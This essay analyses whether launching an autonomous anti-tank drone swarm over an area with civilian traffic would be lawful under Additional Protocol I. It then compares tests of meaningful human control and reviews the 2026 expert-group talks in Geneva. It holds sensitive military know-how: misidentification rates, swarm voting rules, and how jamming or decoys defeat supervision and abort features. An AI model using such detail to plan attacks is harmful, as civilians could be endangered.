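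The rules regulate "attacks", which Article 49(1) defines as "acts of violence against the adversary, whether in offence or in defence". This definition leaves open whether launching twelve munitions is one attack or up to twelve, and whether an attack begins at launch or when a munition selects a vehicle.

Lawyers disagree on both points. The ICRC argues that there is a separate attack each time the weapon selects and strikes a particular object, even if several munitions hit the object together. It also argues that each of these attacks begins when a person activates the weapon. On this view, the launch consists of up to twelve attacks that all start at the same moment.

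The point at which an attack begins matters because only people can apply the law. If an attack began when a munition selected a vehicle, nobody would be making a decision when the rules applied. The ICRC finds support for an earlier starting point in the treaty rules on mines, several of which apply when soldiers lay a mine, not when a vehicle sets it off.

### Is the target a military objective?

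Article 52(2) defines a military objective, and an object has to meet that definition "in the circumstances ruling at the time". A working enemy tank nearly always does. The ICRC generally rejects classifying objects in advance, because their use can change, but it makes a partial exception for objects that are military by nature. The broadest advance classification a commander can make is probably something like "any enemy tank in this area during the next half hour".

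Article 52(3) also requires an attacker who doubts whether an object normally used for civilian purposes is contributing to military action to presume that it isn't. An operator who can't tell whether a shape is a tractor or a tank can wait for a better view. With the swarm, whoever set the threshold for classifying an object as a tank has already decided how much doubt is acceptable. The commander needs to know that threshold and its error rate in testing.

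### Would the attack be indiscriminate?

Article 51(4) prohibits attacks that aren't directed at a specific military objective, attacks with a weapon that can't be directed at one, and attacks with a weapon whose effects the attacker can't limit as the law requires. The reviewer has already asked whether the swarm is indiscriminate by nature, so the commander has to ask whether using it at the planned time and place would be indiscriminate.

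The ICRC gives two examples of indiscriminate attacks that closely resemble this launch. In the first, a commander activates an autonomous weapon against military vehicles when civilian vehicles in the area could reasonably be expected to trigger strikes. In the second, the commander doesn't know whether anything other than enemy military vehicles could trigger one. Even at a 1% false-positive rate, the commander should expect the swarm to misidentify about two of the 200 civilian vehicles, which makes the launch indiscriminate under the first example. The second example applies if the rate hasn't been measured, because the commander then doesn't know what to expect.

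*Bombs Bots and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) disputes the broader claim that unpredictable features make any use of autonomous weapons indiscriminate. It argues that the principle of distinction mainly regulates how people use weapons, not the weapons themselves. This argument is a good defence of launching the swarm in an empty desert, but not of launching it where the commander expects it to hit civilian cars.

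The ICRC thinks that swarms that use machine learning and show emergent behaviour would likely be indiscriminate by nature, because a commander could predict their effects only as probabilities. That is a very broad claim, since artillery crews also work with probabilities and can't say exactly where each shell will land. The important questions are whether someone has measured the probabilities in similar conditions and whether the risk is low enough. The ICRC's argument is much stronger against a swarm whose behaviour nobody has measured, or whose software changes during the mission.

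The law doesn't specify an acceptable risk. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the swarm would make an average of one wrong declaration every five launches. Lawyers could reasonably disagree about whether that is enough to "expect" a strike on a civilian vehicle, but there is much less room for disagreement at 1%.

Under Article 51(5)(a), a bombardment is indiscriminate if the attacker treats several clearly separate military objectives in a town, village or similar concentration of civilians as one. The swarm aims each munition at a single object, so this rule may not cover it. But a commander should be wary of describing "the tanks in this area" as one target if a village lies between them.

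### Is the expected civilian harm excessive?

The proportionality rule appears in Articles 51(5)(b) and 57(2)(a)(iii). It is where the number of attacks matters most.

Suppose nine tanks are in open fields and the tenth is beside a clinic, where a strike would probably kill eight civilians. The commander weighs those deaths against destroying all ten tanks if the launch counts as one attack, but against destroying only the tenth if each strike counts as a separate attack. The commander could easily approve the whole launch on the first calculation and rule out the strike beside the clinic on the second.

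Several states, including the United Kingdom, France and Germany, say that military advantage must be assessed for an attack "as a whole". The ICRC accepts this for concerted strikes, provided the attack as a whole is a finite event and the strikes are sufficiently related. Its example is an air attack on an enemy's air-defence system, in which autonomous munitions destroy individual radars. The value of destroying one radar depends partly on what destroying the others achieves.

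Ten tanks are about the size of a Russian tank company. If they belong to one company preparing an assault, the commander can reasonably say that destroying each tank contributes to stopping it. But the commander still has to judge the strike beside the clinic by what it adds, which may be very little if destroying the other nine tanks would stop the assault. If the ten tanks belong to different units and happen to be in the same area, the ICRC would assess each strike separately.

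Wrong declarations make the calculation harder. Lawyers usually deal with mistaken targets under distinction and precautions, and use proportionality for civilians near a real target. With the swarm, though, mistaken strikes are a predictable result of the launch. At the 5% false-positive rate in the earlier estimate, the commander should expect the swarm to hit about six tanks and six civilian vehicles. If the launch is one attack, the commander might try to justify the harm to civilians by the value of the tanks, but if each strike is a separate attack, destroying a civilian vehicle offers no military advantage that could justify the harm.

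The ICRC's requirement that every possible strike be lawful is also hard to meet, because the commander doesn't know where the strikes will happen. Taken literally, it would rule out almost any launch near civilians, because a tank could always drive past a school bus. The ICRC therefore limits the requirement to reasonably foreseeable changes. A tank driving through the only village on its route is foreseeable, so the commander has to consider a strike in that village even if every tank is now in a field.

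### What must the commander know, and how long does it stay true?

Article 57(1) contains the duty to take constant care, and Article 57(2)(a)(i) contains the duty to verify targets. Attackers must verify targets as far as is "feasible", which means practicable in the circumstances, given both humanitarian and military considerations.

An operator verifies one vehicle. The commander of the swarm has to verify that nothing else in the area is likely to match the target profile. This requires knowing about:

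- tracked machinery at farms, quarries and building sites
- wrecks, war memorials and friendly tanks
- traffic, including evacuation convoys and buses
- schools, clinics and markets near places where a tank might drive or stop
- weather, ground and enemy decoys that differ from the test conditions

Some of this information, such as the location of a quarry, stays accurate for weeks. Someone may also be able to find out whether the quarry's excavators are working. A road closure might last for hours, but the position of a bus is out of date almost immediately.

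If the search area is square, it is 7.7 kilometres across. A car travelling at 50 kilometres per hour can cross it in just over nine minutes, so moving traffic could be replaced about three times during a half-hour search. If half of the 200 civilian vehicles are moving at any moment and traffic is steady, around 320 more will enter in that time. The swarm could then encounter about 520 civilian vehicles, even though an aerial photograph would never show more than 200.

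The information used for the launch also predates the search. If a reconnaissance picture is 15 minutes old at launch and the munitions take ten minutes to reach the area, the picture will be 25 minutes old when the search begins and 55 minutes old at the last possible strike. By then, a tank travelling at 30 kilometres per hour could have moved more than 25 kilometres.

Bode and Watts report that current anti-personnel loitering munitions can fly for 15 minutes to six hours. They argue that long flights over wide areas put more distance and time between a person's judgement and the use of force. Half an hour is near the lower end of that range, but it is still a long time for information about road traffic to stay accurate.

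The commander must also choose means and methods that minimise civilian harm, under Article 57(2)(a)(ii). If operator-guided munitions could destroy the same tanks, the swarm would be hard to justify. The ICRC says that choosing an autonomous weapon can't excuse a failure to take precautions that would have been feasible with another weapon. Heavy jamming may make operator-guided munitions useless, but the commander should still consider a smaller search area, another kind of weapon, or waiting until the tanks leave the road.

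Article 57(2)(c) also requires effective advance warning of attacks that may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it. Warning of this launch would give the tank crews time to hide, so the exception may apply. The commander might still be able to warn civilians days earlier to stay off certain roads, but those who ignored the warning would remain protected. When several targets offer a similar military advantage, Article 57(3) requires the attacker to choose the one where an attack is expected to endanger civilians least. The swarm can't make that comparison, but the commander can set the search boundary to include tanks in fields and exclude those in a village.

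### Can anyone cancel or suspend the attack?

Article 57(2)(b) requires an attacker to call off an attack once they learn that it would hit a civilian object or do excessive harm to civilians. Suppose that five minutes after launch, the commander receives clear and reliable information that buses are evacuating a village inside the search area, but the munitions can't be recalled.

Forces already use weapons that nobody can recall, such as artillery shells, and few people think this makes every shell unlawful. But a shell is usually in the air for about a minute or less, so there is little time for the situation to change, whereas the swarm can keep selecting vehicles for 30 minutes. If the commander could avoid the duty to cancel by choosing a weapon without a recall function, the duty would mean very little. The commander therefore has to consider the lack of recall before launch, when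 it may still be possible to use another weapon or redesign the mission.

The ICRC goes further and wants autonomous weapons designed so that a person can monitor the circumstances and deactivate them in time. Weapons that don't allow this should have an effective self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism, plus a backup that deactivates them. These mechanisms would keep the swarm from remaining dangerous after its mission, but they wouldn't protect people on the buses while the mission is under way.

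### Four hard cases for a tank profile

**The crew is surrendering or has left the tank.** Article 41 prohibits attacking people whom the attacker recognises, or should recognise in the circumstances, as *hors de combat* (out of the fight). This includes anyone who clearly expresses an intention to surrender, or who can't defend themselves because of wounds or sickness, as long as they commit no hostile act and don't try to escape.

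Tank crews have no single agreed signal for surrender. A crew might open the hatches, turn the gun backwards or wave a white cloth. The ICRC notes that France and Belgium treat a white flag as a sign of surrender, while the United States and Canada treat it as a request to negotiate. A target profile based on outline, heat and speed would match the tank whether its crew meant to surrender or to negotiate.

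A munition's camera may clearly record a white flag that no person sees. The swarm's defenders could reply that a distant artillery crew can't see a white flag either. But the swarm's attacker chose to launch a weapon that has a camera and sends no images back, so whether the attacker "should" recognise the surrender depends partly on whether that choice was reasonable. If the commander knew that the tank unit was negotiating its surrender, launching the swarm would be very difficult to defend.

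Soldiers who abandon a tank and run back to their own lines haven't surrendered and remain lawful targets. The empty tank may still be a military objective if the enemy could recover it. Destroying it may also be lawful if the crew has surrendered and is standing well away from it, but the swarm can't measure how far away the crew is.

**The tank is already disabled.** A tank with a broken track can still fire, and one with a dead engine may return to service after repairs, so destroying either can offer a definite advantage. Destroying a burnt-out hull usually offers none, in which case the hull is no longer a lawful target.

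A second strike on a destroyed tank wastes a drone and endangers people who have gathered around the wreck. They may include wounded crew members and the medics treating them, and the law protects both. The example swarm has no reliable way to recognise a destroyed tank, so its commander can foresee this problem before launch.

**Friendly forces have captured the tank.** Distinction protects civilians, not an attacker's own soldiers, so a strike on a captured tank is mainly a matter of military safety. The strike raises a legal problem under the targeting rules if prisoners or civilians are nearby. Article 39(2) prohibits soldiers from using enemy insignia while attacking, so the captors should repaint the tank before they fight in it. New paint may help a human observer recognise the tank, but it won't affect a munition that responds to outline and heat. Civilians can also take a tank, as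 Ukrainian farmers showed early in Russia's full-scale invasion when they towed away abandoned Russian armoured vehicles with tractors.

**Civilians arrive beside a lawful target.** Suppose a bus stops next to a tank at a checkpoint. The tank is still a military objective, and the software has identified it correctly, but the strike may now be disproportionate. A person or the system has to detect the bus before the munition strikes, and a lower false-positive rate in identifying tanks wouldn't ensure that.

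### Nasu's case for the Hunter 2-S

Hitoshi Nasu offered a way to deal with this last case in a 2022 analysis for the Lieber Institute. He concluded that a force could plausibly use the Hunter 2-S, Halcon's anti-armour swarm, lawfully.

Nasu argues that commanders have to ensure that the machine operates within the law's limits, but the machine itself doesn't have to understand the law. He assumes a human operator has chosen the target, so the main decision left to the drones is how many of them should attack it. Military planners already calculate how much force a target requires, and the swarm takes over part of that calculation during the attack.

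Nasu has two other reasons for finding the weapon defensible. If it relies mainly on high-speed impact, it should scatter fewer fragments than a munition with a blast warhead. A force could also restrict it to a battlefield where nobody expects civilians, in which case he considers proportionality "moot".

Nasu distinguishes human error from software error. If an intelligence analyst mistakes a civilian truck for a military one and the drone correctly follows that truck, using the autonomous system doesn't necessarily violate the principle of distinction. The analysis changes if the image-recognition software caused the mistake. He considers an attack indiscriminate if commanders use the system knowing that it has an "intolerable risk of misidentification", or in an environment where it is known to misclassify objects.

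This distinction makes his analysis much less useful to the commander of the example swarm. As Nasu understands the Hunter, its operator chooses an object and the software checks it, whereas the example swarm's software chooses the object by itself. Every wrong declaration by the swarm is therefore a software error. Under Nasu's test, a commander who knows that the software mistakes excavators for tanks shouldn't launch the swarm over an area with a working quarry.

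Nasu also considers an automatic abort, which he calls "shift cold". A laser-guided bomb still has to land somewhere if its crew diverts it at the last moment, whereas a loitering drone could break off its dive and resume circling. Nasu doesn't think the inability to cancel an attack necessarily makes a weapon unlawful if cancellation isn't feasible. But where the technology makes an abort possible, he thinks attackers may have to consider it as a precaution.

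He suggests that the drone could abort if the object no longer matches the target the operator selected, or if it detects unexpected civilians nearby. Only the second trigger transfers well to the example swarm, because no operator has selected a target for the software to check against. A munition could reassess the object as it approaches and abort if the match gets worse, but the same software would still be checking its own earlier identification.

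Detecting people near a tank is a separate task and could prevent some of the worst strikes. A munition that aborts whenever it detects a person outside the tank wouldn't need to calculate proportionality. However, soldiers often walk beside tanks, and the software may not be able to tell them from civilians, so the munition would abandon many lawful attacks. Enemy crews could also learn to protect their tanks with dummies. The munition would also fail to detect people inside a house or bus.

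The integrator should test an automatic abort, because the harm from a strike can't be undone and a munition that breaks off its attack can search again. The ICRC agrees that technical features matter when a commander chooses between weapons, but says that having such a feature isn't enough to satisfy the duty to take all feasible precautions. The commander still needs evidence of how often the abort works.

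### Does a person have to judge each attack?

The ICRC holds that people must determine whether an attack is lawful and can't delegate that decision to a machine. It points out that Article 57 addresses "those who plan or decide upon an attack". It accepts in principle that a commander can make the judgement at activation, without approving each strike as it happens, if limits on targets, area, time and number of strikes make the possible outcomes predictable. In earlier recommendations, it said such limits should enable human judgement and control "in relation to a specific attack".

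Some lawyers want a person involved more directly. They argue that human dignity requires a person to decide whether to attack when military necessity conflicts with humanity, as it does when a tank is parked beside a clinic. A commander who approved the search half an hour earlier has considered that such a conflict could arise, but not the people who are there at the time of the attack.

Others read Article 57 as requiring the analysis but not requiring a person to perform it each time. They would consider a weapon lawful without a human decision on each target if it could take every required precaution. They also point out that states have never agreed that existing law requires human involvement in every target selection.

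The December 2025 draft from the CCW GGE on LAWS calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". According to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3*, states have had to consider whether this could include judgement exercised before a system selects its target. They are still arguing about this, and the November 2026 review conference didn't resolve it. However, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026), the experts may now recommend whether the instrument they develop should be binding.

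The ICRC's focus on what a commander can foresee seems more useful than a rule that depends only on when someone presses a button. If the commander can establish that every reasonably foreseeable strike would be lawful, approving each one separately may add little legal protection. In the example area, the commander can't, because traffic keeps changing and the software will probably misidentify some of it. Either someone would have to look at each target or the mission would have to change.

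### Facts that would change the verdict

On the facts given, the commander should not launch, mainly because the swarm can be expected to strike civilian vehicles. That makes the attack indiscriminate on the ICRC's reading and probably on Nasu's, regardless of how important the tanks are.

| Changed fact | Article most affected | Effect on the launch |
|---|---|---|
| The roads have been closed for two days, and continuous reconnaissance up to launch shows no civilian traffic | 51(4) | Removes the main objection, provided that the closure will hold and no lookalikes remain |
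| The commander limits the search to 4 square kilometres of woodland for five minutes | 57(2)(a) | Makes the area much easier to check; at average density it would still contain about 13 civilian vehicles |
| Tests in similar conditions support a false-positive rate below 0.1% | 51(4) | Makes the launch arguable, but doesn't protect civilians beside a real tank |
| Operator-guided munitions can reach the tanks despite the jamming | 57(2)(a)(ii) | Makes the swarm harder to justify, even if its error rate is low |
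| The tanks are about to attack a town | 51(5)(b) | Increases the military advantage, but doesn't excuse an indiscriminate attack |
| An observer can watch the area and recall the munitions | 57(2)(b) | Allows the commander to respond to buses or a surrender, if the link works and the observer sees them in time |
| The tank unit has offered to surrender | 41 | Rules out the launch unless the commander can exclude that unit from the search |

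## Judging whether people keep meaningful control of the swarm

A commander who rejects the launch over 60 square kilometres can try to save the mission in two ways. The commander can shrink it until they can foresee nearly everything the swarm might hit, or give someone a screen and a button to stop bad strikes. People describe both as keeping a human in control, but they lead to very different weapons, and in this example the person at the screen is the weaker remedy.

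Three launches of the same twelve munitions allow a comparison:

- The original launch covers 60 square kilometres for 30 minutes, among 200 civilian vehicles, and nobody can intervene.
- The desert launch covers 5 square kilometres for ten minutes. A reconnaissance drone has just filmed a column of ten tanks there, in empty desert. Nobody can intervene.
- The supervised launch is the original launch plus one supervisor, who sees each declaration and can veto the strike.

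### Where the phrase came from

In 2013 the British government assured Parliament that its weapons would always remain under human control. Article 36, a British disarmament group named after the treaty article on weapons reviews, replied that the assurance meant little until ministers explained what kind of control they had in mind. The group asked for "meaningful human control" over individual attacks, a phrase that campaigners and then diplomats adopted.

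Article 36 wanted the word "meaningful" to exclude two situations. In one, a machine uses force with no human control at all. In the other, a person presses the fire button whenever a computer prompts them, without understanding what they are shooting at.

By 2016 the group had listed what meaningful control requires. The technology should be predictable, reliable and transparent, and the user should have accurate information about the aim, the weapon and the place. Someone should exercise judgement in good time and be able to intervene, and someone should answer for the result. Richard Moyes, who leads the group, puts it more bluntly in remarks Burak Oktenli reports in the Lieber Institute's *Whose Decision Was It?* (2026). He says human decision-making stops being meaningful if nobody knows how an autonomous decision came about, where its information came from or how old that information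 was. Longo's *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) sets similar requirements for disaster response, where people must be able to understand, contest and answer for what a swarm does.

None of this gives a reviewer a threshold for predictability, and governments never agreed on a definition of meaningful control. The expert group in Geneva has since switched to other terms. UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists an event alongside the September 2026 session with "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'" in its title. The campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots still uses the idea. It wants to prohibit weapons that people can't meaningfully control, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

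### What the rival tests ask

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, 2018) is the most careful philosophical account. It sets two conditions for such control, tracking and tracing.

A system meets the tracking condition if its behaviour responds to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the facts that bear on those reasons. Suppose the commander wants to stop an assault but doesn't want to kill a crew that is surrendering. A system that tracks this reason would behave differently when a white flag appears. The example swarm wouldn't, because its target profile doesn't account for white flags. The "system" includes people and procedures as well as machines, so an operator could supply the missing response. Arguably the commander could too, by launching only where surrender is very unlikely.

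The tracing condition requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system understands its capabilities and possible effects, and recognises their moral responsibility for them. The condition is not met if each engineer understands only one part of the system and the commander understands only the map.

A weapon can meet one condition and fail the other. Tracing is easy for an anti-vehicle mine because the soldier who lays it knows what will set it off, but the mine fails the other condition because a heavy bus will set it off just as a tank will.

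Neither condition requires a person to be directly involved in each attack, so a weapon could in principle attack without anyone's approval and still be under meaningful human control. Someone could also approve every strike on a screen without having any meaningful control.

Since 2021 the ICRC has recommended that states restrict the types of target an autonomous weapon attacks, the area, duration and scale of its use, and the situations in which forces use it. It also calls for effective human supervision, with the ability to intervene and deactivate the weapon in time. Some of these limits already have broad support on paper. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems adopts 2023 report* describes the expert group's conclusion that states should limit the types of target and the duration and scope of operations. A reviewer can measure area and duration, which makes such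 limits easier to check than the philosophers' conditions. But the ICRC gives no figures, so a reviewer still has to decide whether 60 square kilometres is too large an area.

The United States prefers to speak of judgement rather than control. Its directive on autonomous weapons, whose approval steps the swarm would have to pass, requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". American diplomats explained in Geneva in 2018 that the appropriate level varies with the weapon and the circumstances, and that such judgement doesn't require manual control of the weapon. A decision at launch can therefore be enough. This flexibility lets the standard cover weapons from missile-defence guns to loitering swarms, but it also lets an official who wants to approve a weapon call almost any level of judgement appropriate.

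In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) want to replace control with command. In the Australian doctrine they draw on, command means holding responsibility and authority, making decisions and leading, while control is a narrower authority over how others carry out orders. They think meaningful human control assumes machines with little autonomy and people who micromanage them, and that it will stop working as one soldier directs more robots.

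Hepworth and colleagues take as their model mission command, which many Western armies practise. A leader states the purpose, the acceptable risk and the desired outcome, and subordinates decide how to achieve it. Hepworth and colleagues cite four functions of a commander: setting the intent, assigning roles, setting rules and constraints, and monitoring the situation. They concede that machines meet several principles of mission command only in some contexts.

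The complaint about micromanagement is fair against anyone who wants a person to steer each drone, but the tracking and tracing account doesn't require that. The comparison with a subordinate also leaves out a difference that is important for this weapon. A lieutenant who knows that the purpose is to stop an assault can work out that a tank whose crew is surrendering no longer needs to be destroyed, but a munition can't, because it has only a target profile and no purpose to reason from.

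### How the swarm turns several readings into one decision

With a single munition, a person can at least check what it detected. In a swarm, several munitions may produce conflicting readings of the same vehicle, and a rule that engineers set long before launch has to turn those readings into a decision on whether to strike.

Oktenli describes three patterns in the war in Ukraine. In the first, a small group attacks only when every member's own threshold is met. He says early Ukrainian drone teams were close to this pattern, and that responsibility was easy to trace because people gave explicit, recorded confirmations. In the second, which applies to larger operations, success depends on enough drones reaching their targets, and planners accept that many won't. No single drone's conduct shows whether such an operation respected the law. He says Ukraine's use of coordinated autonomy is moving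 toward this second pattern. In the third, one lead element coordinates and the rest follow, as analysts have often described Russian long-range strikes. This makes it easy to identify where the decision was made, but deceiving the leader also deceives all the followers.

The article is a short essay that relies on other institutes' descriptions, and it gives no count of how often either side uses each pattern. The second pattern is also more a measure of success than a rule for choosing targets. Still, an integrator could turn the patterns fairly directly into rules for the example swarm.

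Suppose three munitions look at each vehicle, and keep the earlier assumptions of a 90% detection rate, a 5% false-positive rate and independent errors.

| Rule for declaring a vehicle a tank | Tanks declared, out of 10 | Civilian vehicles declared, out of 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Any one munition is enough | 10 | 29 |
| Two of the three must agree | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| All three must agree | 7.3 | 0.025, or one in every 40 launches |
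| A lead munition decides alone | 9 | 10 |

As with the earlier two-out-of-three vote, correlated errors would narrow these differences.

With three votes instead of two, the swarm hits about 2.4 fewer tanks and 1.4 fewer civilian vehicles, which means giving up roughly 1.7 tanks for each civilian vehicle spared. Whoever chooses the number of votes is deciding how much military success to give up for civilian safety, even though it looks like a technical setting. The engineer who picks it may never learn where the swarm will fly, and the commander, who knows the place, may not know that the setting exists.

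Requiring all three munitions to agree resembles Oktenli's first pattern, but responsibility was easy to trace in that pattern because people gave the confirmations. Without the pilots, the three confirmations come from three copies of the same software, though the log would look just as orderly.

Counting success across the group can hide wrong strikes. If a force is satisfied with seven tanks out of ten, a munition that hits a tractor is counted among the expected losses, as it was in Jacques's model. A reviewer should insist on a separate count of wrong strikes.

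Sari (2026), in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems*, points out that the US directive defines an operator as a person, so a human has to make the assessment it reserves for the operator. Under a leader rule, the lead munition therefore cannot count as the operator, even if its followers only attack what it has selected.

Oktenli concludes that the choice of combining rule is partly a legal decision, and that a reviewer should be able to say where human judgement is exercised in each mode of operation. That seems right, and a force could go further by letting the commander choose the rule before each launch, from a short list of settings with tested error rates. Someone who knows whether there is a village nearby would then make the choice between 7.3 tanks and 9.7.

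He also wants records that nobody can alter, showing when the sensor readings agreed, the software's confidence level and whether its output switched back and forth. He warns that such records can be consistent and still wrong if an enemy has slowly fed the swarm false information. In the example swarm, the records will probably be destroyed with the munitions, because each munition destroys itself and none sends data back, unless the integrator adds a transmitter or a recorder that survives the explosion.

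### How much one supervisor can do

The best-known evidence that one person can manage a large swarm comes from OFFSET, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA. It aimed to let small infantry units direct up to 250 small drones and ground robots in a city. Teams tested their systems at army training sites, with the final exercise at Fort Campbell in November 2021.

Julie Adams, Joshua Hamell and Phillip Walker concluded in *Can a Single Human Supervise a Swarm of 100 Heterogeneous Robots?* (2023) that one person can. They used physiological sensors and an algorithm to estimate the swarm commander's overall workload from five components, such as visual and cognitive load. The estimated workload frequently crossed the threshold for overload, but the commander still completed the missions.

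That is impressive compared with the 2007 prediction of five vehicles per person. But it comes from one team in one exercise, so it shows that the job is possible and is little evidence of how an average soldier would cope in difficult conditions. The commander's job also differed from that of the supervisor of the example swarm. OFFSET commanders gave orders to groups, such as surrounding a building, and software chose which robots would go. Printed tags stood in for opponents and hazards, and the commander did not have to judge a hundred times whether a blurred shape was a tank or an excavator.

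Ukraine assigns far more people to each drone. According to *Ukraine experiments with small groups of low contact high autonomy drones*, a typical three-drone mission has a crew of three: a planner, a navigator and an operator who can abort the mission. At that ratio, twelve munitions would need twelve people.

In the supervised launch, twelve declarations spread evenly over 30 minutes would give the supervisor two and a half minutes for each, which looks comfortable. But tanks often travel together, so the munitions may well find them together. If all twelve declarations arrive within two minutes, the supervisor has ten seconds for each to notice the alert, study the picture, look for people nearby, decide, and send a veto that reaches the munition before it hits.

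At a 5% false-positive rate, about six of the twelve declarations are wrong. If a proper look takes 30 seconds and the supervisor always judges correctly, the supervisor can examine four vehicles in two minutes and will veto about two strikes on civilian vehicles. The other eight strikes go ahead unexamined, and about four of them hit civilian vehicles. The two munitions that the supervisor stopped go back to searching.

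A supervisor who rushes through all twelve will make mistakes. Catching two out of every three wrong declarations in ten seconds would be impressive, but two strikes would still hit civilian vehicles.

The operator's display is another problem because, as Longo points out, software has already filtered, combined, scored and ranked what appears there. If the swarm sends a tight image of the supposed tank, the supervisor may be able to tell it from a tractor but won't see the bus parked 20 metres away. Longo also warns that operators can keep formal responsibility while losing any practical chance to interrupt. He is writing mainly about emergency services, but ten seconds per strike is a very clear example of this.

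#### When silence means attack

Most of the danger in this arrangement comes from relying on a veto, because the munition strikes if the supervisor does nothing. An attack can therefore go ahead because the supervisor is distracted or because a jammed radio link blocks the veto. An enemy who jams the link makes the launch unsupervised again, possibly without intending to.

The integrator could reverse this, so that a munition strikes only after the supervisor approves. In the same two minutes, a supervisor who takes 30 seconds per vehicle and makes no mistakes would approve about two tanks and reject about two civilian vehicles. The other eight munitions would loiter until the supervisor reached their pictures. Reviewing all twelve pictures would take six minutes of a 30-minute flight.

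A munition that has to wait before striking may lose its target under trees, since a tank moving at 30 kilometres per hour covers three kilometres in six minutes. The swarm would also depend on a working link, and jamming is the main reason to want an autonomous swarm. An army that can't rely on its link doesn't really have a supervisor, yet that is the only case in which it would need the autonomous mode for these strikes.

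### Applying each test to each launch

The desert launch exposes far less ground for far less time. Multiplying area by duration gives 30 square-kilometre-hours for the original launch and about 0.8 for the desert launch, a 36-fold reduction. The absence of civilian vehicles matters even more, because a swarm with a 5% false-positive rate can't mistake a civilian car for a tank if there are no cars.

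The tight limits may also make the mission fail. A square search area of 5 square kilometres is 2.2 kilometres across, so a tank moving at 30 kilometres per hour can cross it in four and a half minutes. The commander would have to catch the column while it is halted, or draw a long, thin search area along its route.

| Test | Original launch | Desert launch | Supervised launch |
|---|---|---|---|
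| Article 36's list | Fails: untested weapon, outdated information, no way to intervene | Close to passing after tests, but nobody can intervene | Fails when declarations bunch together |
| Tracking | Fails: a bus or a white flag changes nothing | Mostly passes, because few such facts can arise in ten minutes | Passes only for what the supervisor has time to notice |
| Tracing | Fails until someone understands how the whole swarm behaves | Passes once the commander knows this | Fails for the same reason as the original launch |
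| ICRC's limits | Passes on target type only | Passes on target type, area, duration and absence of civilians; fails on supervision | Passes on target type; has supervision mainly on paper |
| US "appropriate levels of human judgment" | Doubtful | Probably passes after tests | Doubtful, and depends heavily on the display and the time available |
| Human command | Fails on monitoring | Passes on intent and constraints; weak on monitoring | Passes on monitoring, but through the micromanagement its proponents reject |

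The original launch does not clearly pass any of the tests. The American standard is the closest to allowing it, because a commander exercises judgement before launching, but that judgement rests on information that may be wrong ten minutes later.

The tests give different results for the desert launch because they differ on whether people must be able to intervene after launch. Suppose the tank crews raise white flags in the third minute. Nobody can stop the munitions, so the launch fails the ICRC's requirement for supervision and Article 36's requirement for timely intervention. A commander who had no sign of a surrender before launching has probably exercised enough judgement to meet the American standard. Whether the launch meets the tracking condition depends on how strictly the condition is read. On a strict reading it fails, because the swarm doesn't respond to a white flag, however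 unlikely one is. A more lenient reading would count the commander's careful choice of place and time as part of the system's response.

The lenient reading is more useful in practice, but it excuses the launch only if the commander had a real reason to think surrender unlikely, for example because the column was advancing and firing. If the unit had been sending out messengers all morning, neither reading would excuse the launch.

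The supervised launch does better than the desert launch if control is judged by whether a person can stop a strike, but worse if it is judged by what that person knows and how much time they have. The supervisor mainly helps by sorting tanks from other vehicles. That is valuable, but the commander still sent twelve munitions into traffic without knowing their error rate.

The desert launch keeps more human control than the supervised one, even though nobody watches it, because a person picked that column, saw the ground around it, and left little time for the facts to change. Adding a recall signal would answer most of the remaining objections, since a commander watching one column for ten minutes can spot a white flag far more easily than a supervisor watching twelve pictures at once. A recall signal that is sometimes jammed would still help, as long as the launch is acceptable without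 it.

People would have much more control in the supervised launch if the munitions needed approval for each strike, if they showed supervisors the surroundings as well as the target, and if no more of them searched at once than the supervisors could handle. With those changes, the swarm would no longer be an autonomous weapon by the ICRC's definition, since a person would approve every strike.

### What the expert group agreed in September 2026

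States have been arguing about these questions in Geneva since 2014. Their expert group adopted a text on 4 September 2026 without choosing between the tests. The United Nations' transcript of a later meeting, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, records a summary by the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch. By his account, the agreed elements require control and human judgement to ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict, and require that people can understand how the weapon will be used and what effects to expect in different circumstances. They also cover measures to reduce risk and preserve responsibility.

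Delegates negotiated even the order of the words. The phrase "human judgement and control" in earlier drafts was changed to "control and human judgement", which makes it less obvious that a human has to do the controlling. Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) had urged states to attach "human" to both "control" and "judgement". According to a United Nations transcript, Greece's delegate preferred the original version but accepted the change because the text made clear elsewhere that humans exercise the control.

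Other changes were more substantial. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia, the United States and others insisted on weakening provisions that had wide support. The final version dropped references to design and development, to ethical considerations, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Three of those last four closely match items on Article 36's list. Human Rights Watch nevertheless considers the text a sufficient basis for negotiating a treaty. Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute, but also wanted to negotiate from the final text.

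Shortly before the group adopted the text, Türkiye's delegate said that its references to control and human judgement create no new legal standard and should not be read as requiring constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use, according to the United Nations transcript. On that narrow interpretation, a commander's decision at launch may be enough control over a swarm.

### Where governments stand

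The United States opposes binding rules. In early October 2026 it proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding document, according to Excélsior's *Los países enfrentan el desafío de regular los "robots asesinos"* ("Countries face the challenge of regulating 'killer robots'"). The ICRC and campaign groups wanted a treaty within one year.

Russia also considers existing law sufficient. Its delegate told the September meeting that autonomous weapons could reduce the harm of war and that he saw no convincing argument for extra restrictions. He called human control an important element of compliance and said each state should decide on the specific forms and methods of that control. A state that counted the launch order as a form of control could accept this position and still launch the example swarm over the 200 vehicles.

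Britain has been more cautious than either side. At the same meeting, its delegate warmly welcomed the expert group's text, wanted to preserve the consensus behind it, and asked for a new mandate that could attract broad support, but didn't call for a binding treaty. British policy on military AI requires "appropriate human oversight", which is about as flexible as the American wording.

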